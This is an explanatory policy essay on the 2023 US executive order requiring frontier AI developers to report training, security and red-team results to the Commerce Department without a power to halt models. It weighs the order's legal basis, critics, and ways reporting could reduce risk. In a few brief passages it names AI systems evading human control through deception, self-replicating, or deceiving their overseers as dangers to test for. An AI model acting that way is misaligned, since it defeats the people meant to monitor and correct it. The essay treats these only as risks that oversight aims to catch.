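# Did mandatory US frontier-model reporting without a power to halt models make AI safer?

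## What the 2023 reporting duty was, and why its value is disputed

From January 2024 to January 2025, the US government required the companies building the most powerful AI models to tell it what they were training, how they protected their work and what their safety tests found. Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created this requirement. The section did not give officials a power to halt, meaning legal authority to stop, delay or reverse the training or release of a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

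People still disagree about whether that year of reporting made AI any safer, partly because the reports were confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that, at the time of the repeal, the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked.

### Models, computation and testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. When Biden signed the order, the best-known example was GPT-4, made by the company OpenAI. Developers train such a model by running a program that works through an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The weights are in effect the finished product, so someone who steals a copy can run the model without any restrictions the developer placed on its own service.

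A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI trends, also calls it a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks.

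Red-teaming is structured testing to find dangerous abilities or failures in a model. A red team might try to get a model to help with a biological weapon, or test whether the model can break into a computer system. The developer's staff or outsiders can do this work.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industry and national defence. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* gives the example of the government using the act during the COVID pandemic to raise the supply of N95 masks. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and the order used this power to require the reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, collected them.

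### What section 4.2(a) required

The duty applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models. These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful across many contexts, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the dangerous abilities.

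A company that was developing such a model, or had shown an intent to, had to report any current or planned training and the physical and digital security around it. It also had to report who owned and who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. Finally, it had to share the results of red-team tests and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's performance on those tests. Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they developed AI models.

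The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, 270 days to write guidance for red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, the red-teaming clause required companies to report only the results of tests they had conducted on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons therefore had no results on that danger to report during this period.

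Section 4.2(a) also did not require companies to report before releasing a model. They had to provide information "on an ongoing basis". A report on planned training would normally arrive long before a release, but the test results might not. The Philadelphia Inquirer and Scientific American nonetheless both described a duty to report before release.

### How large a model had to be

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told TIME in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify. The order therefore set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Secretary defined something better.

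No model had reached the reporting threshold in October 2023. Epoch AI estimated, as TIME reported, that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as much compute. But the compute used to train AI models had been doubling roughly every six months, a pace that would close a fivefold gap in about fourteen months. The threshold was deliberately set above existing models. A senior official told CIO Dive that it would not catch any system then on the market and was meant for the next generation.

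For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of that maximum.

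Compute has weaknesses as a legal trigger. Scharre called it a "crude proxy" for capability, which was what officials cared about. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that companies might aim for the same performance with less computation, particularly if they feared for their trade secrets. The threshold was also high, at ten times the 10^25 operations that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that pose systemic risks. As late as September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its model and cluster thresholds, and noted in the Federal Register (2024) that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". On that assessment, for much of the time it was in force, the duty applied to plans, computing clusters and models still in training, and to very few finished products.

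### From voluntary commitments to repeal

The legal duty arrived six months after companies had promised to do some of the same things without one.

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of non-binding commitments to the White House, which Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) summarised. They included security testing before release and sharing information about managing risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).
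- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the relevant kind. It beat the deadline by two days.
- 11 September 2024: BIS published a proposed rule that would have made reporting quarterly.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Work on the proposed rule and the requirement to submit safety results both stopped that day, IAPP reported.

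### What defenders expected from it

Helen Toner, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, gave TIME the simplest argument for the duty. She said a handful of companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous. She called that "kind of crazy" and read the order as the government insisting on being better informed.

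Other supporters valued the order mainly as groundwork for later regulation. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin told Scientific American that the order was not much of a regulation in itself but was a big lead-in to one, because officials have to understand a technology before they can regulate it. She was referring to all the information-gathering in the order, including company reports. Zvi Mowshowitz read the full text and reached a similar view in *On the Executive Order*. He thought the compute thresholds were reasonable but found very little concrete action in the order, and he valued it as a foundation for whatever the government might do later.

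BIS gave reasons closer to defence planning. It argued in the Federal Register that officials needed to know which models were secure and reliable enough for military use, and what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that the country could prepare for hostile states or non-state groups using them. A related argument is that officials should be able to respond faster in an emergency if they already have a contact at each company and a legal right to an answer.

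Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the reports would let the department judge whether a company's precautions were enough, and that it planned to hold companies accountable, but the order did not say how. Toner called it "totally unclear" what would follow if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, believed the government would prevent the release or even order the model deleted. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought using the DPA this way would be a stretch.

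### Two kinds of sceptic

Critics of the duty wanted opposite things, though many of them thought it would produce little besides paperwork.

Some thought the duty too weak. In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, welcomed the order as a start but complained that a company could still release a product with clear risks as long as it told the government. He wanted something like the approval process for new drugs, where the regulator looks for evidence that benefits outweigh risks. Marcus had only the White House's summary to work from, but Mowshowitz read the order's text and also concluded that developers above the threshold had to report but could otherwise do as they liked. Mowshowitz also raised the possibility that people might mistake the order for real action and so delay taking any. Axios'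 *What's in Biden's AI executive order* noted that the order did not set up a licensing regime for the most advanced models, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had embraced the idea.

This view persisted after the order ended. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, responded to a new executive order on AI in June 2026 by asking for mandatory government review of models before release, with authority to block those that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

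Others thought the duty was an unjustified burden and wanted it ended. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House subcommittee that the DPA exists to spur production in emergencies, that there was no emergency, and that reporting would produce no additional AI. Chilson said it would instead produce "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own. At the same hearing, according to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, cited a warning from John Villasenor, a Brookings Institution scholar, that the reports would amount to a target list for foreign hackers. Mace also pointed out that intruders had broken into Raimondo's own email account the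 year before.

The Democratic side replied that the president had acted because Congress had not. Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings, told the House Oversight Committee that the president had used the DPA "in absence of congressional action".

Some of the complaints about burden do not match the text of section 4.2(a). Mace spoke of companies surrendering their secrets daily, and another witness, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, spoke of red-teaming run by the government, but the section required neither. Carl Szabo of the trade group NetChoice warned, in FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* (2023), that bureaucrats could shut down any AI investment on a whim. The reporting duty included no such power, and its absence troubled Marcus. The paperwork also looks modest. BIS estimated that its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies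 newly reporting, which, if shared among 15 firms, is about eight weeks of one employee's time at each. The worry about theft is harder to dismiss, because a legal promise of confidentiality does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the information.

Chilson and the order's defenders can agree that it set a precedent by showing that a president could compel AI companies to report, but the defenders see that precedent as a benefit and Chilson does not.

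### What the duty has to be compared with

The objection most relevant to safety is that the duty may have changed very little, because companies were already cooperating with the government. Blanchard noted that almost every company the duty could reach was voluntarily working with the government on AI safety, and gave this as a reason none was likely to sue. Fortune (2023) contrasted the companies' voluntary offer in July to share information with the legal requirement to do so from October.

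The duty should therefore be judged by its added value, meaning how much it reduced harm beyond what voluntary sharing would have achieved. Suppose a company found that its model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, and reported this to BIS. If the company would have told officials anyway under its July 2023 commitment, the duty added nothing. Otherwise, it added value only if someone used the report to reduce harm. Added value can also be negative, if hackers steal the reports or the duty delays a stronger law. Measuring added value doesn't settle the constitutional complaint, since a duty can reduce harm and still exceed a president's authority.

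Three questions follow for the evidence.

1. Was the information new? Officials may have learned things from the reports that companies would otherwise have withheld, delayed or left vague.
2. Could anyone act on it? Without a power to halt, officials would have needed some other way to reduce the danger, such as persuading the developer, warning likely targets or preparing defences.
3. Did the duty leave anything behind? Even a year of redundant reports might have trained staff, established a method or given later legislators something to copy.

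The reports could have reduced harm directly only if the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, because officials gain nothing from information they already have or cannot use. The answer to the third question could differ from both.

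## What the law let the government demand, and what it did not let it stop

The reporting duty was enforceable, and a company that refused to report risked a court order and a criminal conviction. But neither the executive order nor the DPA penalized a company that truthfully reported a dangerous model, or gave officials a clear way to stop the model.

### The power to demand answers

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *The AI Executive Order* that such an order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) without naming a section. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified section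 705 as the likely basis because the order's wording closely followed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later cited section 705 in its proposed rule.

Section 705 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* allows the president, or an agency acting on the president's behalf, to require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect a company's records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the act. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS has mostly used Section 705 to survey particular industries, and it collected the AI reports through a survey too.

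Under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*, a company that receives one of these surveys must answer completely and on time. It can't give totals when BIS has asked for specifics, and it can't refuse because it has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the company doesn't comply, BIS can issue a subpoena. If it defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to answer, and under section 705 the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

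Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The prison term and the contempt power are more serious threats, especially to the executives who would decide whether to refuse.

Section 705 also protects the answers. BIS treats everything in a survey response as confidential, and an official who wilfully discloses it faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The government may publish the information only if it determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. Officials could therefore, in principle, have put pressure on a developer by publishing an alarming test result, but section 705 gave them no other way to use the contents of a report against the company that sent it.

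BIS's rules also forbid it to ask for data it can already get from an adequate and authoritative source. By sending the 2024 survey, BIS implicitly judged that voluntary sharing had not given it what it needed. This is only weak evidence that the reports contained anything new, because BIS makes this judgement itself and the president had ordered it to collect the information.

### How quarterly reporting would have worked

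The survey reached only the companies that BIS had identified and written to, so any developer BIS overlooked would have had no survey to answer. A rule proposed in September 2024 would have closed this gap by requiring companies to come forward themselves, but it never took effect.

Under the procedure in the Federal Register, a company would have had to email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it planned to train a model above the compute threshold, or to acquire a large computing cluster, within the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct them. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have had seven days to reply but could have requested more time.

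A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm that each quarter, and could have stopped only after seven such quarters in a row. This would have helped BIS notice when a company stopped frontier work, and made it harder for a company to stop reporting unnoticed.

The proposed rule had no separate deadline for urgent findings, so they could have gone unreported for months. Suppose a company finished answering BIS's questions on 15 May, and on 16 May a test showed that its model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The next quarterly notice would have been due on 15 July. If BIS had sent its questions that day, the company would have had until 14 August to describe the result, 90 days after finding it. BIS could have used section 705 to ask sooner, but it would first have had to suspect that there was something to ask about.

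BIS said the rule's purpose was to assess the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the country's military and security needs. It wanted to know how many companies were building these models, first of all to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of more of them. Its second concern was the reliability and security of models for military use.

BIS discussed dangerous capabilities last. It said that information about them would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures, or whether it needed "to ensure that adequate safeguards are in place" against theft and misuse. The mention of safeguards is the closest BIS came to suggesting that it might intervene with a developer, but it didn't explain how it would do so or what it would do if the developer disagreed.

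Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the purpose differently. In a talk at the Hoover Institution on 26 January 2024, which Bullock and colleagues quote, she said that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it". The legal mechanism was a survey of industry, although her description sounds like safety regulation.

### What the rules left out

Neither section 4.2(a) nor the proposed rule required a developer to test its model. NIST's planned guidance on red-teaming might have grown into a testing requirement, but BIS published its proposed rule after the deadline for that guidance and still required reporting only on tests that a company had conducted. Since only companies that ran tests had results to report, the rules might have discouraged some from testing.

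The order did not require any model tests, a point commentators have often missed. TIME wrote in 2023 about what would happen if a model "failed the required safety tests". In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two specialists in AI policy, described the order as requiring model testing.

The order also set no minimum level of safety for models. Companies had to describe what they had done to meet "safety objectives", but Morrison Foerster noted that the order did not specify those objectives. If a developer had reported that its model gave a novice some help with a biological weapon, neither the developer nor BIS would have had a legal standard for deciding whether that was too much help.

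Finally, a bad result had no legal consequence. Section 705 of the DPA penalizes people who refuse to provide information or who leak it. Section 706 lets the government ask a court to stop violations of the act, but releasing a dangerous model is not a violation. A court could therefore have used section 706 to make a company report, but not to keep its model off the market. BIS's general notice to survey recipients also promises that individual answers will not affect eligibility for government funding.

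Another part of the order suggests that the White House knew it had not settled whether or how to control models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report on this danger and to make recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of such models (Federal Register, 2023). In the meantime, Biden ordered companies to report on them.

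### What experts expected after a bad report

Toner, Hammond and Blanchard disagreed about what would happen after a bad report because they disagreed about how far the president's powers extended. The White House did not respond to TIME before publication.

Toner thought the uncertainty showed the limits of presidential power. She said the order left the next step to Congress, because the White House could manage only a tentative first version of some measures. At a briefing Toner attended, a senior official said Biden had told his team to find every lever and pull them all. If that was accurate, the lack of a power to halt models suggests that the team found no lever it trusted for that purpose, though it may instead have decided that such a power would be bad policy.

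Hammond, who expected the government to step in, argued that presidents had recently used the DPA to force companies to produce things they did not want to, and that the act could also force them to stop. Blanchard disagreed. He considered even compulsory disclosure a "very aggressive" use of the act, and thought that action against the developer of an unsafe model might lead to a lawsuit.

The text of the DPA supports Blanchard. It expressly gives the president only one power to block private business, which is to stop a foreign takeover of an American company if the takeover threatens national security. Congress added this power in 1988 but has not added a similar one for dangerous products, which makes it harder to argue that the act's general wording already provides it.

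Hammond could still have been right about what would happen. A president who believed a model was about to help terrorists would probably not have waited for a settled legal opinion, and a company might have cooperated rather than fought in court. But this power would have been informal, and its strength would have depended on the president, the company and how frightening the evidence was.

### Other powers officials might have tried

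The most obvious candidate for a power to halt models was Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Under it, the government can require a company to put defence-related orders ahead of its other work. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary to promote national defence.

The Institute for Law & AI memo described two ways to turn these powers into a limited licensing system. Officials could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met certain safety requirements, or they could order developers that didn't meet them to prioritize other work. The second approach might delay a model by keeping its developer busy, though it wouldn't formally ban the model.

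Both would have been unprecedented. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a report for Congress by Neenan and Nicastro (2023), found that no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Agencies used Title I at least 73 times in response to COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021, but the Institute for Law & AI observed that they used it in the traditional way, to increase production.

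Title I also bars the president from using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips might have qualified, but a finished model would have been a poor fit, because developers can copy it at little cost and the worry would have been that too many people had access to it.

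Export controls were a more practical tool, and BIS already ran them. BIS can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022, restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia. In theory, BIS could also have restricted the transfer of a model's weights abroad, or even a foreign national's access to them inside the United States.

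But these controls would not have stopped an American company from training a model or selling access to it at home. They also generally exempt software published for anyone to use. This is a serious gap, because a developer that publishes its weights can't take them back. If BIS had tried to prevent publication, the developer could have argued that this violated its freedom of speech. Courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software on that ground in the 1990s. The Institute for Law & AI thought the government might have a better case with model weights, which humans can't read.

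The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden used this law in Executive Order 14110, but only for a separate set of rules about foreigners who rent American cloud computing. His message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*) described these as record-keeping and reporting requirements. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that a president could go further and require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling their services abroad. Such a requirement would not have covered domestic sales, and the law's exceptions for "information" and "informational materials" might have exempted some transfers of models.

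The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already reached several settlements in which companies agreed to delete models built with illegally collected data. It could also have tried to argue that releasing a model without proper safety work is an unfair practice. It would have had to argue each case separately and show that the release was likely to injure consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Preventing biological weapons is very different from protecting consumers, and the FTC had shown little interest in taking on that role.

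Other laws were narrower still. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can ask a court to block the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. This might cover a model that could produce such data, but it would not help with other dangers. The president can put safety conditions in federal contracts, but a company can avoid them by giving up government business. In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to shut down certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. These devices may technically include data-centre computers, but no president has ever used this power.

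The DPA did offer one way to pause by agreement. Section 708 allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protects the companies from antitrust lawsuits for carrying them out. Developers could have made such an agreement to stop training larger models if one of them found a dangerous capability. The president would first have had to find a possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have had to conclude that nothing less harmful to competition would work. In October 2023, Neenan and Nicastro could find only two active agreements of this kind, both in shipping.

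Supporters of government action were more hopeful about these laws. *The White House Chapter*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, listed the DPA and the emergency economic powers among the tools the White House could use to address AI. Bullock and colleagues also thought further use of several of these laws was likely. But when they asked whether existing law could support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models, their short answer was "no". A one-off emergency order would have been easier to attempt than a permanent licensing system, but officials would still have had to stretch a law that Congress wrote for something else.

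The gap has outlasted the Biden order. Ball and Frazier concluded in May 2026 that the president probably could not force developers to submit their models for government vetting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, issued the following month, did not go as far as licensing.

### Whether the act covered even the reports

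Some critics argued that the government had no right to demand even the reports. Twenty states objected to the order in a comment to NIST in February 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported the next month that members of the House Oversight Committee were divided over whether Biden had abused the DPA.

Section 705 allows the government to demand information only for the purposes of the DPA. In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that these purposes come down to ensuring the country has the goods and services it needs for national defence. The order also mentioned discrimination, bias and the displacement of workers, which Mehra considered too vague and too distant from defence. Presidents had traditionally used the act to deal with tangible shortages, and AI was not in short supply.

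Mehra thought a court might therefore have rejected the reporting duty. The Supreme Court showed in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case about President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills, that it would not simply accept a president's view of presidential power. More recently, the court has developed the major questions doctrine, which makes judges hesitate to find that Congress has handed over a decision of great economic or political significance. Mehra suggested the cost of compliance and the intense political debate about AI might be enough to trigger it.

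The best reply to Mehra is that the reporting demand itself, in section 4.2(a), was about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Mehra took the language about bias and jobs from the order's general statements of purpose and principles. The DPA's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure protection and homeland security, which covers efforts to prevent terrorism. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also stressed that the act contains many different authorities, some of them potentially broad.

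Section 705 also does not require a shortage or an emergency. It expressly permits studies of what American industry can do for national defence, and the act's statement of policy calls for continuous assessment in peacetime as well as in emergencies. Bullock and colleagues considered it "legally dubious" to claim that the DPA covers only production or that the government needed a national emergency to use it. The major questions argument also looks weak because the duty only required information, from at most 15 large companies.

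The reporting duty was still unusual. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, and its surveys had normally been one-time, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into Americans' lives. Ball and Frazier saw the power to collect information as a minor provision meant to help administer the rest of the act. No court had to decide how far that power reached, because nobody had sued by July 2024 and the order was repealed six months later.

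The two sides disagreed less than it appears. Mehra accepted that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. On that view, much of the problem was how Biden had justified the demand and how closely the questions fitted a defence need. BIS's proposed rule supplied much of the missing justification in its pages on military equipment and cyberattacks.

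The industrial-planning justification defends the reporting duty as a way to gather information about an industry, which section 705 plainly allows, but it does not support an order to withhold or delete a model. The more the government relied on this justification to defend its right to collect information, the harder it would have been to claim that the same law let it stop a company whose answers were alarming.

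## How reports could reduce risk without a power to halt a model

A safety report reduces harm only if someone acts differently because they read it or had to write it. As the law firm Steptoe noted of the proposed rule, BIS could only collect data, so reporting would have to make people safer by some means other than BIS halting a model. There are at least five such means, and each depends on conditions that the 2023 order only partly met.

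### Preparing defences

If officials learn that a model has a dangerous ability, they can protect the likely targets before anyone attacks them, even if they can't halt the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal based on interviews with 66 experts, gives a hypothetical example. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in the software behind critical infrastructure. The developer tells the government, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the result while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws so that they can be fixed, and policymakers impose security requirements on developers. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

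If a report revealed a biological danger, officials could ask companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully. They could also warn allies, or have intelligence agencies watch for foreign groups that want the same ability.

The proposal holds that defenders will have enough time for all of this only if hostile groups don't yet know that the ability exists or can't get a model that has it. That time may run out if the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. A defence must also be possible. Engineers can often patch a software flaw quickly, but a new pathogen may have no treatment for years.

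Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argued that companies were sharing information too late for anyone to do much with it. They wanted developers to report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. They compared these to the skills a thief needs before robbing a vault, such as handling tools and picking locks. Officials who hear about such skills early have longer to prepare. The 2023 order gave early notice of training plans, but a training plan shows only that a large model is coming, not what it will be able to do.

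Under the proposed rule, a finding could have gone unreported for 90 days, a long time by the industry's standards. Encode, an advocacy group, cited news reports that a leading developer gave its safety team nine days to test a model before release, and that the team judged the model unsafe after further review.

A timely report can also go to the wrong people. BIS doesn't defend power grids or hospitals, so it would have had to pass the information on. *Coordinated Disclosure* concluded that BIS was not in a position to share information obtained under section 705 across the government on the scale that might be needed. For some dangers, such as a model that deceives its overseers, it was unclear which agency should receive the warning.

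### Persuading the developer

Officials can also ask a developer to limit who uses the model, strengthen the security around its weights, or pause the project. The company would be more likely to agree if it thought officials might otherwise try export controls or another existing law. Persuasion should work best on a company that already partly agrees and would welcome government backing for an expensive delay.

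Reporting without a power to halt a model should work worst on a company that fears its rivals. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer that is using AI to speed up its own AI research. Its safety staff ask for a slowdown, but its leaders refuse, arguing that a less careful competitor would soon build an equally dangerous system. Officials with reports from every leading developer would be better placed than any one company to judge whether that was true, but section 705's confidentiality rules would have made it hard for them to share their conclusion.

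### Making companies more careful

Reporting could improve safety even if no official ever acted on a report. Developers who know they must describe their tests and security to the government may test more thoroughly and secure their systems better. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues thought that mandatory reporting of safety evaluations could deter developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety (*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024).

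Preparing the report might also reduce risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that BIS had underestimated the work involved, because companies would have to coordinate their lawyers and the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, modelling, red-teaming and business forecasts. It asked for annual reports instead. A defender of the reporting requirement might count some of that work as a benefit, since a lawyer who has to approve a bad test result for submission will probably ask what the company is doing about it.

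But deterrence works only if companies expect a poor answer to have consequences for them. The order gave them little reason to expect any, because it set no minimum standard. Kolt and colleagues expected some of the pressure to come from outside experts checking developers' claims, but outsiders can't check claims in confidential reports. BIS could have used its own inspection powers, but it would have needed staff who understood what they were inspecting.

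### Learning how to regulate

Reports might also help the government write better rules. *Coordinated Disclosure* quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers follow them, and build their own expertise. More specific rules could come later. Detailed rules offer more certainty, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality.

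Opponents of heavy regulation also have a reason to want reporting. Pistillo and Stix pointed out that poorly informed regulators may regulate too much as well as too little.

What officials learn from reports can improve the rules only if it reaches the people who write them. BIS held the companies' answers, not Congress, and so few companies were reporting that even an anonymous summary might have revealed which one had a problem. The knowledge can also be lost if experienced staff leave or a new administration isn't interested. But even if no dangerous model appeared, officials could still learn from a year of uneventful reports what a reasonable rule would look like.

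### Knowing whom to call

Wasil and colleagues divide emergency preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials, and responding. They worried that escalation would fail because a junior official who received an alarming report didn't know whom to tell, or told a superior who didn't understand why it mattered.

A company that reports regularly already knows which government office to call, and the office knows who at the company can answer technical questions. In an emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights, this could save hours or days. But the government contact needs enough authority to call in the right people, and those people need a plan. An official who normally sends out questionnaires may have neither. Of the benefits of reporting, this is also the one companies could most easily provide by sharing contact details voluntarily, without a legal duty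 to report.

### A simple model of the benefit

The argument about added value becomes clearer with a formula:

**yearly benefit = p × m × r × L**

- **p** is the chance that a dangerous capability appears in a given year.
- **m** is how much the duty raises the chance that officials learn of it in time.
- **r** is the chance that officials, once they know, act effectively.
- **L** is the loss they avert if they do.

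Suppose a dangerous capability has a 5% chance of appearing each year. The table compares a pessimistic and an optimistic view of the reporting duty, using illustrative numbers.

| View of the duty | p | m | r | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 L |
| Optimistic | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.008 L |

The optimistic benefit is 16 times larger because m and r are each four times larger. If the averted loss were $10 billion, the reporting duty would be worth $5 million a year on the pessimistic view and $80 million on the optimistic one.

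The objection that the reports were duplication concerns m. If officials already had a 90% chance of learning about the danger through voluntary sharing, m could not be higher than 0.1, however good the reports were. The objection that officials had no power to halt a model concerns r. Officials may have struggled to persuade developers without that power, but r would still be above zero because officials can warn a utility or patch a system without the developer's permission. Because the terms are multiplied, either objection would reduce the product to zero if it were completely true.

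The formula also treats m and r as independent, which they probably aren't. Mandatory reporting adds information only when a company would otherwise have withheld it, and such a company may also be the least willing to cooperate once officials know. Officials would then tend to have the least success persuading companies in the cases where mandatory reporting had revealed something new, so the value of those reports would depend more on what officials could do without the company's help.

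The formula leaves out deterrence. If a company improves its security because it must describe that security to BIS, the benefit comes before officials learn anything and would exist even if m and r were both zero. The formula also leaves out most of the benefit of better rules, because that benefit comes in later years. A low value for p × m × r × L therefore does not by itself show that the duty was worthless.

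### How a reporting duty could backfire

Even Kolt and colleagues, who generally favoured reporting, warned that a legal obligation to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Economists have worked out the logic for ordinary products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. Let π(h) be a firm's profit when buyers know that the expected harm is h, and let E mean the average over everything the test might show. If the firm must publish what it learns, the test is worth

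E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm, before subtracting the cost of testing. This is the average profit with the result known, minus the profit when buyers assume an average risk. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result can keep silent and earn s, the profit of a silent firm. The test is then worth

E[max(π(h), s)] − s.

Firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. They can limit the damage from bad results by staying silent, and good results are worth more because buyers are suspicious of firms that say nothing. Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure could be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra testing outweighed the harm from hidden bad results.

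The result doesn't fully apply to the 2023 order. It assumes that bad news reduces a firm's sales, but reports to BIS were confidential and customers never saw them. A developer would instead have feared leaks, pressure from officials, or stricter laws later. Because the order gave no power to halt models, a bad report was less harmful to the developer, which probably weakened both the incentive to avoid testing and the incentive to be careful.

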